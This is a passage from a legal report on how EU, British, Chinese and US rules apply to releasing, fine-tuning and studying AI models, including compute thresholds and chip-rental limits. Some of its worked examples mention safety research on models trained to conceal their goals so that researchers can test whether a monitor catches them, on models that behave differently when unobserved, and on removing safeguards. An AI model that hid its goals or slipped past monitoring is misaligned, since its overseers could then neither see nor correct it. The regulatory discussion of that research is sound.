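Neither the EU nor the British control list appears to have an entry for model weights. The EU takes most of its entries from international agreements, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, but the United States created its former entry for model weights, 4E091, on its own. The EU list includes "neural computers", but these are machines whose hardware can adjust the connections between components, not trained models. EU countries can also keep national lists, so a laboratory should check its own government's list too.

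A specialized model could still fall under another entry. The EU controls technology "required" to develop, produce or use listed goods, so its rules might cover weights trained to reproduce controlled missile designs. Aalto University's *Subcategory E*, a Finnish guide for researchers, says it can be "(very) challenging" to tell whether research involves dual-use items, because new work doesn't clearly match existing entries.

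An item's absence from the control list matters more in Europe than in the United States. Unlisted American weights are still classified as EAR99, so the Entity List applies to them, but the EU regulation has no such residual class. A developer in Paris can send unlisted closed weights to a company in Shanghai without authorization, unless sanctions or an end-use control applies. Publishing the weights therefore changes less under European export law than under American law.

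This freedom does not extend to American closed weights that a European laboratory has received. US reexport rules still apply to them, so the laboratory has to comply with both systems.

### End uses and technical assistance

Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, a government can require authorization for an unlisted item that may be intended for:

- weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them;
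- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally.

An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs authorization. Article 5 has similar rules for cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. These controls work much like an American is-informed letter, since a laboratory can suddenly need permission to export a file that is not on any control list.

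It isn't clear whether publishing a model's weights puts them beyond the Article 4 powers. The public-domain exclusion appears in the notes to Annex I, while Article 4 covers items outside that annex. A government would gain little by requiring authorization for a file that everyone can download. Still, someone who knows that the recipient runs a weapons program should not rely on the exclusion.

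The EU also regulates technical assistance, which includes advice, training and passing on skills, even by telephone. Under Article 8, a person needs authorization once a government warns them that their help relates to a listed item intended for one of the uses in Article 4. The rule covers help to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the EU, which is the closest the regulation comes to a deemed export. It exempts public domain information, basic scientific research and help to residents of certain countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

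A researcher in Munich can therefore teach a visiting Chinese engineer to fine-tune a published chatbot. She would have to be much more careful if he wanted help applying it to a listed missile component. EU countries may also extend the control to unlisted items.

Britain has comparable controls on weapons-related exports and assistance. In 2022 it widened its control on military end uses and added China to the countries covered. As a result, a British laboratory may need a license to send China model weights that are not on the control list, if the government tells it that the weights may have a military use.

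### Research under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI, whether or not anything crosses a border. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, uses 10^23 training operations as a rough lower limit, and many small research models fall below it.

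Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The AI Office (2025), the Commission's AI unit, noted in a consultation that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release.

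Neither paragraph clearly covers a study of a commercial model already on the market. This rarely matters to a safety laboratory, because the duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, and a researcher doesn't become the provider by prompting a model or reading its activations.

### Lighter duties for open-source models

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

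Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because releasing weights reveals little about what the developer trained them on.

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The license must also let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these conditions strictly. A research-only license does not qualify, nor does one that charges large companies. A developer may verify users for security if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also place narrow safety restrictions on dangerous uses.

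Many models that count as published under US export rules will therefore fail the European test:

| Feature of the release | Prevents publication under US export rules? | Prevents the AI Act's open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on passing the weights on | Yes | Yes |
| License for research use only | Not by itself | Yes |
| Fee for large companies | Not by itself | Yes |
| Form asking for contact details | Probably not, if everyone gets the file | Yes, unless the data serves only the model's security |
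| Classification as a model with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The AI Act's stricter test for openness makes sense because the Act and export controls have different aims. Controlling exports of a file that anyone may copy is futile, even if its license forbids commercial use. The AI Act rewards developers for openness that helps other people build on their work, and a ban on commercial use would largely prevent them from doing so.

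### Models with systemic risk

A model loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the former US entry 4E091 and also applies to open models. All three models in the earlier comparison of US rules, including the open one, would exceed it.

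Their providers would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model had met or would meet the threshold. Under Article 55, they must also test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties continue throughout a model's life, which makes them hard to meet for open-weight models because the developer cannot see what users do with them. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this difficulty and concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users.

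A provider can argue that its model is not risky despite its size. The European Commission (2025) will compare the model with the most advanced ones available at the time, so an open model trained with just above 10^25 operations should have a better case as the leading models improve. The provider has to prove its claim, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission regards safeguards as ways to manage a risk that still exists, so promising good ones isn't enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky if its abilities or impact justify it.

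### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission considers someone who modifies another developer's model to be the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Suppose a safety team in Amsterdam downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the same approximation that BIS used, six operations per parameter per token. The original training took:

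6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The team trains a version that conceals its goals, to see whether a monitor can catch it, and uses 200 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^8) = 8.4 × 10^19

This is one 25,000th of the threshold. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would finish the job in about six hours, but would need almost 17 years to reach the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the team can compare token counts. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become the provider.

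If the team cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Amsterdam project would use about 1/400 of the lower figure.

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission says to count only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, computation used to generate private training data also counts, so a team that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to include all 100. The count excludes evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and the training of a larger model whose answers a team uses for distillation. Entry 4E091 could count that training, so it was harsher on researchers who use distillation.

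When a team becomes a provider by modifying a model, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the team takes on the much heavier duties of Article 55.

The Commission says that when a model is fine-tuned through an API, control over the weights may help decide who modified it. This suggests that a researcher who supplies training data to a host is less likely to be the provider if the host keeps the resulting weights.

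### Whether computation is the right measure

The threshold of one third of the original computation is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that people who modify a model can add capabilities or weaken its safety features, which can make rules for the original developer ineffective.

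The Commission's approach is reasonable in most cases, because a low threshold would turn thousands of ordinary fine-tuners, including most safety teams, into regulated providers. The Commission also implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes when it assesses systemic risk. That expectation works less well for an open model, because the provider can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards but can't easily stop them.

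Regulators could directly measure how a modification changes a model's behavior. Pacchiardi, Burden and Martínez-Plumed (2025) considered comparing a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a modification, and using indirect measures such as computation and data. They found it difficult to say how much change makes a model new, and suggested experiments to test whether the indirect measures predict changes in behavior.

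The one-third figure is only indicative, so a team that releases a much more dangerous version of a model could be treated as a provider even if it stays below that figure. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass one third. A team well below the figure can therefore reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider.

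### Studying a modified model and releasing it

The Amsterdam team can keep its deceptive model on its own machines without placing it on the market, even if the model is dangerous. Other laws may still apply to what the team does with it. This would change if the team used the model for something other than research. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, so using the model to screen job applicants could count.

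The Commission lists the first upload of a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. A model can be placed on the market even if it is supplied free of charge. But the Act requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity, and a university could argue that sharing a research model is not commercial. The Commission assesses such cases individually.

Releasing a small fine-tune usually makes little difference under the rules for general-purpose models, because the team is still below the modifier threshold. But a team that releases a large model it trained itself can become a provider with all the duties in Article 53. If several institutions develop a model together, the Commission says the provider is usually the project's coordinator, but it can also be the consortium itself.

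A license that restricts the model to research would help such a team argue that the model exists solely for scientific research and so falls outside the Act under Article 2(6). But if that argument failed, the restriction would disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. A permissive license secures the exemption for a model without systemic risk but weakens the argument that the model exists solely for research.

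### Access to closed models

The AI Act doesn't give independent researchers a right to examine closed models. Providers must give technical documentation to the authorities and certain information to companies that build products with their models, but they don't have to give either to a university that only wants to study a model.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when other information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A researcher could therefore examine the internals of a closed model on the Commission's behalf, but the Commission would choose the researcher and the purpose.

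The voluntary code of practice comes closer to providing independent access. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models with systemic risk, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. There is an exception for models that are similar to or safer than others. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings. These commitments could be very useful to a safety laboratory, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and a researcher it turns down has no right to access under the code.

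### What changed in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

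The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before enforcement began and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The research exemptions, the open-source exemption and the 10^25 threshold did not change.

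One of the two amendments that matter to researchers lets developers and users of AI models process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious biases. They must meet several conditions, including showing that synthetic or anonymized data would not work.

The other rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier can break this rule without intending such use if the system predictably produces the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A team that removed an image model's safeguards and released the result as a working tool could therefore violate the Act even if it did very little training. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is also legally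 risky, because the exception for legitimate testing depends on national law.

### What Britain has in force

Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the United Kingdom had no framework aimed at advanced open-weight models and that an AI bill was expected that year. The government did not introduce one. British developers of general-purpose models therefore have no domestic equivalent of Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, and the distinction between open and closed weights matters mainly for export controls.

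Other British laws still apply to AI laboratories, including those on data protection, computer misuse and online safety. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is particularly relevant to closed weights because it lets ministers review and block foreign and domestic acquisitions of sensitive assets. These can include software and technical information as well as companies. In July 2022, the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Ministers could presumably review an agreement that gave a foreign partner the right to use a university's unpublished weights, even though the weights are not on any export list.

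Safety testing of models is voluntary in Britain. The AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, relies on agreements with developers and has no statutory power to demand access. The safety commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are not legally binding either. An independent researcher who wants to study a closed model needs the developer's permission, as in the EU.

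The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU, including British laboratories that offer models there. A London team that trains its own general-purpose model and offers it commercially to users in France has to comply with Article 53. If the model meets the open-source conditions and has no systemic risk, the team doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU, but it still has to publish a summary of its training data.

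## Chinese rules on releasing and studying models

As of early December 2026, Chinese developers can generally publish model weights without an export license. But since 16 October they have had to register some AI exports with the government first, and the government has proposed requiring licenses to export the most powerful models. Foreigners don't need the Chinese government's permission to download a published Chinese model. Researchers who work in China or with a Chinese partner have more rules to check.

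### Two sets of export rules

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technology. Regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024. Both are the legal basis for the Ministry of Commerce's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), which lists the dual-use items that need a license. China's dual-use controls do not appear to name general-purpose AI models. But the law lets the government temporarily control unlisted items, and an exporter needs a license for any item that it knows could endanger national security.

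Like the US deemed export rule, the law can apply to transfers within the country. It covers Chinese citizens and organizations that provide controlled items to foreigners, so giving a controlled file to an American in Beijing can count as an export.

A separate catalogue, under the Foreign Trade Law, lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad (prohibited) or may send only with a license (restricted). Since 2020 it has restricted a few AI technologies, including speech synthesis and personalized content recommendation. It has no entries for large models, but the government plans to add some.

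### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November, and the revision was still a draft in early December.

Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of these tests:

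- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold matches the one in the former US entry 4E091. The third test could cover an efficient model that is well below the other two thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, according to Rong. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

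The draft would also prohibit exports of models of any size that provide services after training on "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". China's data laws define core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. Important data is a wider class whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health.

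Some other entries could affect safety research more directly. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. They would also restrict exports of some technology for AI agents, such as planning methods that can split a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of the subtasks. A Chinese team that builds a strong agent to test a model's hacking ability might therefore need a license to share it privately with a foreign partner, or be barred from doing so.

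### Whether publishing weights is an export

China's regulations define technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Licensing technology is an ordinary way to export it, and an open license gives people abroad permission to use the model. This weakens the argument a developer could make that uploading a free file is not an export under this definition.

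The Commerce Ministry evidently takes the second view. In the transcript published by CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for automatic licenses and other simplified procedures. In most cases, exporters could proceed as soon as they had reported the export. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, through an open release or an academic paper.

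The first release of a restricted model would therefore need an export license, but later copying would not. An earlier section considered a similar option for the United States, licensing only the first release, but the Chinese license would be automatic. Under current US law, uploading weights to make them public is not a controlled export.

Rong applies the exclusion to the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are available under the permissive MIT license. ERNIE 5.0 would not benefit from the exclusion because it is closed. A developer that had trained a model on core data would be unlikely to get an automatic license to publish it, because prohibited technology cannot be exported even with a license.

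The spokesperson also said that giving foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a web page would not be a technology export, a question that US law has left unsettled. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing the model abroad would therefore count, although a developer that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. A researcher in Toronto could query ERNIE 5.0 without any Chinese export license, but Baidu would need one to put the weights on her university's server. Baidu might get that license automatically, because the draft also offers automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources.

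### What developers must do now

The registration requirement already applies and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter of a technology on the draft list must register before it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. On the form, the exporter states who will receive the technology, in which country, and for what purpose. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. The requirement also applies to exports that were already under way on 16 October, so a Chinese laboratory that agreed in September to share an unpublished model with a foreign partner may have to register before sending it.

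DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like government approval. The original post, Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports only that the companies registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The ministries' notice requires registration and doesn't mention waiting for approval, so the original wording fits the law better.

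No public report describes Beijing stopping an open release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the government could stop one by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason.

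Events since then suggest that officials will accept a good deal of cyber risk. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, even after the September findings about the hacking ability of a Zhipu model. The registration requirement was already in force by then.

In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. The October draft changes the rules only mildly for open models. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. This seems right, because once developers have to apply for a license, even an automatic one, officials know about each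 release in advance and have a legal procedure that they could later make stricter. A laboratory that depends on future Chinese models should plan for that possibility, though a later change in the catalogue wouldn't affect weights it has already downloaded.

### Foreign acquisitions and staff travel

China has blocked a foreign acquisition of an AI company. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in summer 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, according to Rong. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

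The State Council's regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes them as governing the movement of AI companies and their shares, while the catalogue identifies the technology the state wants to protect. Neither stops a foreign researcher from studying a published model. But the Manus case shows that technology developed in China can remain under Beijing's control even after a company moves its staff abroad.

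Limits on travel are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such advice is not a published rule, so a foreign host can't look up whom it covers. A facility that invites staff from a Chinese developer should plan for the possibility that they can't come.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on models |
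|---|---|---|
| Existing technology catalogue | In force | Restricts some AI technologies, but has no entry for large models |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October 2026 | Covers listed technology that a developer transfers or licenses abroad |
| Licenses for the most powerful models | Proposed | Automatic for open releases |
| Export ban on models trained on core data | Proposed | Would probably prevent an open release |
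| Review of foreign acquisitions | In force | The government can block or undo a purchase |
| Outbound investment regulations | In force since 1 July 2026 | Govern companies that move business or ownership abroad |

### Research under the generative AI measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers ordinary public chatbots. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that providers had completed the filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

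The assessment is partly about politics. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers were to test answers for a long list of risks, beginning with content that undermines socialist values, and achieve a pass rate of at least 90 percent on sampled questions. They were also to use only base models filed with the authorities, which made it hard to build a public service on a foreign open model.

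Under Article 2, the measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Such research is exempt regardless of where the model comes from, whether it is open, or what the researchers ask it.

Suppose a university in Beijing and one in California want to study how an American open model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it is being observed. They download the weights to a server in Beijing for 40 researchers from the two universities to use. The published weights don't need a US export license. Because only the project's researchers can use the model, China's generative AI measures don't apply, so the team doesn't have to file the model with regulators or train it to give politically acceptable answers. Other Chinese laws on content and security still apply to the researchers'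 work.

If the team put the model on a website where anyone in China could chat with it, the team would be offering a service to the public, even if the site were free and called a research demonstration. Recruiting volunteers to attack the model is harder to classify because the measures do not define "the public". Fifty people who have signed up for a supervised experiment look like research participants, whereas an open sign-up page that admits thousands looks much more like a public service. The team could avoid the question by running the sessions in its own laboratory.

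The project may also produce new weights. If the original model has 70 billion parameters and ranks far below the top ten, a fine-tuned version would meet none of the three proposed tests, and the Beijing team could normally send it to California. Training it on important data could change this. The draft describes models that "provide services" after such training, so the entry might not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory, but a team would be unwise to rely on that wording before the ministries explain it.

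The American partners must still check US rules before they share unpublished code with the Beijing team, especially if its university is on the Entity List.

### Sending data and findings abroad

A shared evaluation usually needs data to cross the border in both directions. China's rules on these transfers are separate from its technology controls. They count letting a foreigner remotely read a dataset stored in China as sending the data abroad, even if nothing is downloaded, whereas letting a foreigner query a model through an API would not be a technology export under the October draft.

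Most test material should fall under an exemption in rules that the internet regulator issued in March 2024. The exemption covers data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A set of mathematics questions and a model's answers would normally qualify.

Records of conversations with real users are more sensitive. For an organization that doesn't run critical infrastructure, the procedure depends on how many people's data it has sent abroad since 1 January of that year:

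- For ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people, it needs no special procedure.
- For 100,000 to 1 million people, or for sensitive information about fewer than 10,000, it needs a standard contract with the recipient or a certification.
- Above those limits, it needs a security assessment by the regulator.

The Beijing team can share chat logs from 8,000 users without a standard contract if the logs contain only ordinary personal information. If some of the users discussed their health, the team needs a standard contract or certification. Even when it needs neither, it must meet the general requirements of privacy law, such as telling people about the transfer and usually getting their consent. These rules don't apply if the team removes everything that could identify a user, but that is difficult with free conversation.

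Important data needs a security assessment in any amount. Organizations have to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told them it is or have published a description that covers it. This helps teams testing ordinary chatbots, but a team working with maps, genetic data or industrial control systems should ask first.

Under a separate rule, in force since September 2021, China bars people from giving unpublished vulnerabilities in network products to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's supplier. If the model in Beijing finds a flaw in an American company's software, the Chinese researchers can report it to that company but not to their partners in California. A joint project on hacking ability should therefore test models on flaws that are already public, or on programs the team has written with deliberate mistakes.

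### China's lists of American organizations

China keeps restricted-party lists, and two of them are partly suspended. In April 2025 it put 16 US organizations on its export control list, which bars exports of dual-use items to them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of these controls by two months from 10 November 2026. The suspension replaces the ban with case-by-case review, so exporters must still apply for a license to send these organizations dual-use items.

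The unreliable entity list is broader, barring listed organizations from trade connected with China and from new investment there. China added 11 US organizations in April 2025 and has suspended the measures against certain firms for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Chinese companies may apply for permission to deal with them. Both suspensions are due to end around 10 January 2027, as is the US suspension of its affiliates rule.

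China keeps a third list under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets it freeze an organization's property, refuse visas and forbid people in China to deal with the organization. China added seven US companies to the list in August 2026 in response to American measures against Chinese products and firms, according to the Japanese trade-control center CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). The November extensions do not cover this list.

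These lists matter most for joint projects. A listed American company can probably still download a published Chinese model, since the export control list applies only to dual-use items and the proposed catalogue excludes public technology. A ban on all trade or dealings could restrict more, particularly if the company wants support from the developer or paid access to the developer's servers. An American university that isn't listed can work with a Chinese laboratory, but if a listed company is funding the project or supplying equipment, the Chinese laboratory may have to apply for permission or withdraw.

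## Computing power in a shared facility

A facility that studies only published weights still needs chips to run them, and BIS controls exports of the most advanced ones. In the earlier example, researchers from Beijing and California can download an American open model to a server in Beijing without a US license. But if the server contains Nvidia's advanced chips, whoever sent it there normally needed a license.

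The Commerce Control List covers these chips in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them in 4A090. BIS already required a license to send them to an organization headquartered in China, even if they were going to another country. But the organization could rent identical chips in a Malaysian data center, because BIS had said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

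### What the November rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the EAR. A person now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips within a foreign country when three things are true:

- The person knows that a data center will use the chips to provide computing power to others.
- The customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.
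- The volume of computing power is "significant", which means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined speed.

About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that figure. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a whole, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over connected buildings. Putting American chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.

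Suppose a facility in Toronto orders 1,000 H100s from an American supplier and plans to let a university in Beijing use 60 of them. The supplier doesn't need a license under section 744.24, because 60 chips are far below the limit. A year later, the facility wants to rent 800 chips to a company in Shenzhen. The facility itself would need a license first, even though no hardware would move, because the rule also covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips. It would need the license even if it had bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

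"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, so a supplier that ignores obvious signs that a customer is Chinese can't claim it didn't know. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and to check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns part of a customer or controls it, even through another company. This check is broader than the license test. A London laboratory with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder probably has no Chinese parent, but its supplier would still have to find out who controls it.

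BIS reviews license applications case by case, which gives applicants a better chance than the presumption of denial that applies to Zhipu.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to covered customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that don't get one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

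BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. A provider relying on this exemption has to be sure what its customer is doing, since the same chips could also train a language model. The exemption would be of little use to a university studying recommender systems, because its work is probably not commercial.

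### Chips for five more countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that someone will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The 12 million limit does not affect this requirement, so a university in São Paulo could need a license for a single server even if no Chinese organization will use it.

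American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt in these countries if the supplier reports the transactions monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A researcher in São Paulo can still log in to a facility in California or London. No chips go to Brazil, and Brazil is not in Country Group D:5, so her university isn't a covered customer. For an international project, remote access to existing servers is therefore much simpler than buying a server for each partner.

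### Two projects in the rule's units

The Commerce Control List defines a chip's TPP by its maximum speed and the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform about 500 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips, so an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

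A modest interpretability project might record activations from an open model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits with plenty of room for the activations. Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, so the server's aggregate TPP is about 128,000.

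For the large training run, take Model C from the earlier comparison of closed weights, which needed 3 × 10^26 operations. TPP measures speed, so the calculation also needs a duration. Suppose the developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed. Each H100 then performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition separately. The developer needs:

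3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 96,000 chips

| | Interpretability project | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 8 | About 96,000 |
| Aggregate TPP | 128,000 | About 1.5 billion |
| Compared with the 12 million limit | About 1 percent | About 128 times |

A facility would have to run 94 of these interpretability projects at once for covered organizations to cross the limit. On 750 chips, the large training run would take about 32 years.

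The limit still allows substantial training runs. In 90 days, 750 H100s could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Because newer chips are more powerful, a little over 200 of Nvidia's B300s would reach the limit.

Because TPP measures speed, it doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a month exceeds the limit, while renting 100 for a year doesn't, even though the second customer gets about 50% more computing. A facility can therefore stay under the limit by capping how many chips covered users can access at one time. The cap should be enforced technically, because a Chinese university whose jobs can spread across all 1,000 chips in the Toronto facility arguably has access to all of them.

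BIS sometimes calls the customer "an entity" and sometimes "companies", so it is not obvious whether two Chinese universities using 400 chips each count separately. A cautious facility would add their chips together.

### Universities, employers and American data centers

Chinese universities probably count as covered organizations. BIS uses the word "entity" when it explains the license requirement, and that word ordinarily includes universities. BIS has also put many universities on its Entity List, and its concern about military research would apply to a university laboratory too. Its summary of the rule does refer to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, which might suggest that it had only businesses in mind. Even so, a facility would be unwise to rent 800 chips to Tsinghua University on the assumption that the rule covers only companies.

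Whether a user is covered depends on their organization, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen employed by the University of Toronto is not covered, but a Canadian employed by a laboratory headquartered in Shanghai is. The London office of a Chinese company is covered through its parent. The deemed export rule, which does depend on nationality, doesn't apply here because it covers technology and source code, and running jobs on a chip teaches the user nothing about how to make it.

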